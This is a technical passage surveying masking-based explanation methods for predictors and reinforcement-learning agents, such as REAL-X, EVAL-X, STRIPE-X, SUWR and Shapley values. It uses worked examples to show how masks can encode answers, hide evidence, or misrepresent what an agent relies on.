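Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a case with three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, in which REAL-X's approach can fail. The answer has a 90% chance of equaling *a* when *c* is 1, and a 90% chance of equaling *b* when *c* is 0. Suppose a selector may keep only one bit, and it keeps *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0.

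A predictor trained on random masks learns that a matches the answer 70 percent of the time (90 percent when c is 1 and 50 percent when c is 0). It therefore predicts that the answer equals a whenever it sees a, and it treats b the same way. This selector shows each bit only when that bit is reliable, so the predictions are right 90 percent of the time. A selector that always showed the same bit would reach at most 70 percent accuracy. Training against a random-mask predictor therefore rewards the selector for using c without showing it.

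Puli and colleagues define a mask as encoding if knowing that the selector chose it changes the probabilities of the answer, even when the values of the kept features are already known. In the example, seeing a's value gives 70 percent confidence in the answer, and knowing that the selector chose to show a raises this to 90 percent. In a simulation where REAL-X could keep only one feature, it produced encoding masks for at least 80 percent of inputs. In a test with images of cats and dogs, where it could keep one of four patches, it did so for every image.

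Puli and colleagues proved that masks with the best possible EVAL-X score do not encode, but a limit on mask size, such as the one-feature limit here, can make that score unattainable. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice of mask. In the image test, an encoding mask scored higher than a fixed mask on EVAL-X (−0.41 against −0.61, where higher is better) but lower on STRIPE-X (−0.87 against −0.61).

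Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set the stricter condition that the probability of choosing a mask may depend only on the values of the features it keeps. They tested several methods on a problem with ten yes-or-no features, small enough to calculate the best accuracy possible at each mask size without leakage. REAL-X, L2X and INVASE all exceeded this limit, which is possible only if their masks carry information beyond the values of the features they keep.

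REAL-X also has a practical difficulty. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, argue that a random-mask predictor is hard to train when a constant replaces the removed features, and that a poorly trained predictor guides the selector poorly. They placed a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing and set the task of identifying the digit, so any pixel kept from the clothing was a mistake. When the masks kept about 10 percent of the pixels, filling the gaps with varied, plausible values led to fewer mistakes than filling them with a constant, as REAL-X does.

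A mask with a good EVAL-X result can still contain a code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways of deliberately encoding a film review's rating in which words are selected. One passed the EVAL-X check at every length tested, from 10 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other passed fully at 50 tokens or more. REAL-X and EVAL-X protect against simple codes like L2X's single pixels, but neither guarantees that a mask shows all the information behind an answer.

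Masks made to explain one particular answer have a related problem, which is that they can hide evidence against that answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a patient with a 55 percent chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation leaves out the word "denies" from the note "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80 percent. They count REAL-X among the sounder methods because it does not build its mask around one answer. Using a separate mask for each of an agent's actions could mislead in the same way. For example, the mask explaining a move to the left could hide the evidence for moving right.

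### When an agent's mask can carry a message

Puli and colleagues point out that a mask fixed for a whole task cannot encode, because it reveals nothing about the current state. The final masks that de Haan and colleagues found for imitation learning are fixed in this way, so they cannot encode either. De Haan and colleagues also trained their policy on random masks, much as REAL-X trains its predictor.

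The risk is greatest when the network that produces a mask for each frame is trained together with the network that uses the mask, as in Itaya and colleagues' agents and Krauss and Yairi's action predictors. Krauss and Yairi also trained new predictors on the finished masks, but those predictors could have learned to read a code in the masks too. Shi and colleagues froze their driving agent, so it couldn't learn a code, but their mask network could still have exploited the agent's reactions to blacked-out images.

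Selective Particle Attention falls between these cases. In the catching game, its attention vector changes too slowly to show where the circle is in each frame. But the vector changes with reward, so the network can use it to identify the current reward rule, as it may have done in the photograph task. Even the game's unchanging background map could indicate the rule if the mask kept it only in blocks where circles earned points.

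To test for this, one could train a new value network on random masks and give it the current rule as a separate input. If the background map served only as a label, keeping it would no longer improve the new network's predictions.

### Several masks can be equally good

Even a fixed mask may be one of many that would get the same score. In the original catching game, for example, the mask could keep roundness, redness or both, because the two maps always match.

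Selective Particle Attention averages its masks, so each map's weight depends on how many masks of each kind the collection happens to contain. The table assumes that every mask keeps paddle position and background.

| Masks in the collection | Attention vector |
|---|---|
| All keep roundness only | (0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Half keep roundness, half keep redness | (0.17, 0.17, 0.33, 0.33) |
| All keep both | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

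In the second row, roundness and redness each seem half as important as paddle position, but the agent needs one or the other as much as it needs paddle position. The averaged vector would be the same if half the masks kept both maps and half kept neither. Looking at the 250 masks before averaging would distinguish these cases, because maps that can replace each other would rarely appear in the same mask.

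Random resampling can also eliminate one of the alternatives by chance. If the two kinds of mask in the second row always scored the same and no new masks were added, this would take about 350 updates on average, by the standard formula for random drift. Two runs could therefore end with opposite masks, one suggesting that the agent uses shape and the other that it uses colour. This may be one reason Blakeman and Mareschal saw different vectors for the same target.

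The number of good masks grows quickly with more duplicates. Ten pairs of interchangeable maps would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, equally good masks, because a mask can keep the first map, the second, or both from each pair.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid an arbitrary choice between duplicate features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses them to divide credit among the features an agent observes. A feature's credit is the average change from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the features, so two features that always make the same difference get equal credit.

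For the catching agents, let a set of maps be worth 1 if the agent acts as before with only those maps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the maps are added one at a time, with zeros in place of the missing ones. For the agent with the fallback, adding roundness raises the set's worth from 0 to 1 only if paddle position and background are already in the set and redness is not. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so roundness gets a credit of 1/12.

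| Agent and replacement | Roundness | Redness | Paddle position | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the fallback, zeros | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Agent that follows red, zeros | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either agent, values that fit the other maps | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

When removed maps are replaced with zeros, the credits correctly show that one agent ignores roundness. When they are replaced with values that fit the remaining maps, the credits don't differ between the agents, because the missing redness map can be filled in from the roundness map alone. Equal credit then means that the two maps contain the same information, and it isn't evidence that the agent uses both.

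New data can distinguish a colour mask from a shape mask if colour and shape no longer go together. Suppose a blue circle and a red square fall, and the agent catches the square and earns nothing. A mask that keeps only redness leads to a predicted return of 1, while one that keeps only roundness leads to a prediction of 0, because the circle is out of reach. At the particle filter's usual strength of 10, the redness mask's weight is exp(−10), or 0.00005, compared with 1 for the roundness mask. If 250 particles were evenly split between these masks and the update used only this frame, the expected number of redness masks left would be 0.01. If the update used ten frames and the masks gave the same predictions for the other nine, the redness mask's relative weight would be exp(−1), or 0.37.

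This result would show that earning points depends on shape. Finding out which property an existing agent follows would require testing it with its weights frozen.

### Predicting value and choosing actions

New objects don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. For example, the particle filter's score for paddle position falls as the catching agent improves.

Suppose the agent catches the same share q of the circles in every column, and the positions of the circle and paddle together determine whether it catches a circle. A mask that keeps both positions allows a perfect prediction of the return. Without the paddle's position, the best prediction is always q, and the average squared error is q(1 − q). For an update with this average error, the last column of the table gives the weight of a mask without the paddle map relative to one that keeps it.

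| Circles caught | Average squared error without the paddle map | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

A feature can also matter for predicting value but not for choosing actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a small grid in which the best move is always north. The agent can expect a return of 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. Without knowing the row, the best prediction is 8.5, so learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the prediction by 0.5. Yet knowing the row has no effect on what the agent does or earns.

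Their tic-tac-toe example resembles the paddle case. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the predicted return is always zero. No square on the board affects that prediction, even when the agent has to block the opponent's two in a row.

Neural networks also partly separate the two kinds of information when the actor and critic have separate encoders. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* compared such agents with agents whose actor and critic shared an encoder, on 16 video games. Compared with the shared features, the separate critic's features contained 48 percent less information about which action the agent had taken, and the separate actor's contained 23 percent more. The separation was incomplete because information about value rose in both, by 41 percent for the critic and 37 percent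 for the actor.

The best remedy is to score a mask on the policy itself, using either the agent's actions or the reward it earns. These two measures can give different results. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a junction where both routes are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign determines its action but doesn't affect its reward.

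*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines separate measures for behaviour (the agent's choice of action) and outcome (the expected return when the policy has access only to the chosen features). Behaviour is the right measure for finding out what an agent relies on when it acts. A mask chosen by reward alone could leave out a road sign that affects the agent's actions but not its return.

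### Relevant on average or in one frame

A mask fixed for a whole game can also be wrong about a single decision. The agent that follows red moves according to the sign of c − p − 2b, where c is the column marked by the redness map, p is the paddle's column and b is 1. The table shows the effect of replacing the redness map with zeros in two frames.

| Circle's column | Paddle's column | With redness | Without redness |
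|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 − 8 − 2 = −5, left | 0 − 8 − 2 = −10, left |
| 9 | 4 | 11 − 4 − 2 = 5, right | 0 − 4 − 2 = −6, left |

Removing the redness map changes the agent's move in the second frame but not in the first. The agent needs the map to play the game, but the map is a poor explanation of why it moved left in the first frame.

Averages can also hide a feature that matters only occasionally. In Seaquest, the oxygen gauge is most important when oxygen is low. Suppose removing a map raises the squared error by 1 in one state out of 100 and doesn't change it in the others. The average error rises by only 0.01, so with a penalty of 0.02 per map, the mask would leave that map out. The particle filter would often miss it too, because few of its updates would include a state where the map mattered.

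Positive and negative effects can also cancel when averaged. In the grid where north is always best, knowing the row changes the predicted return by −0.5 in the lower row and +0.5 in the upper row. If the agent visits both rows equally often, the average effect is zero. Averaging the absolute values of the effects would avoid this.

A separate mask for each frame can show these differences, but it also makes encoding possible. Oosterhuis and colleagues designed SUWR to avoid this trade-off. It reveals features in steps, and each choice depends only on the values already revealed. The first choice has to follow the same rule for every input because nothing has been revealed yet. On small pictures of clothing, SUWR did better with six patches than a fixed mask did with ten.

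Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on prediction tasks, not on game-playing agents. On an agent, SUWR would need several steps for every frame, and the policy would have to handle partly hidden input. If the agent is already trained, removing maps one at a time in the frames of interest is simpler. With 512 maps, this takes 512 runs of the policy per frame, but testing every pair would take another 130,816.
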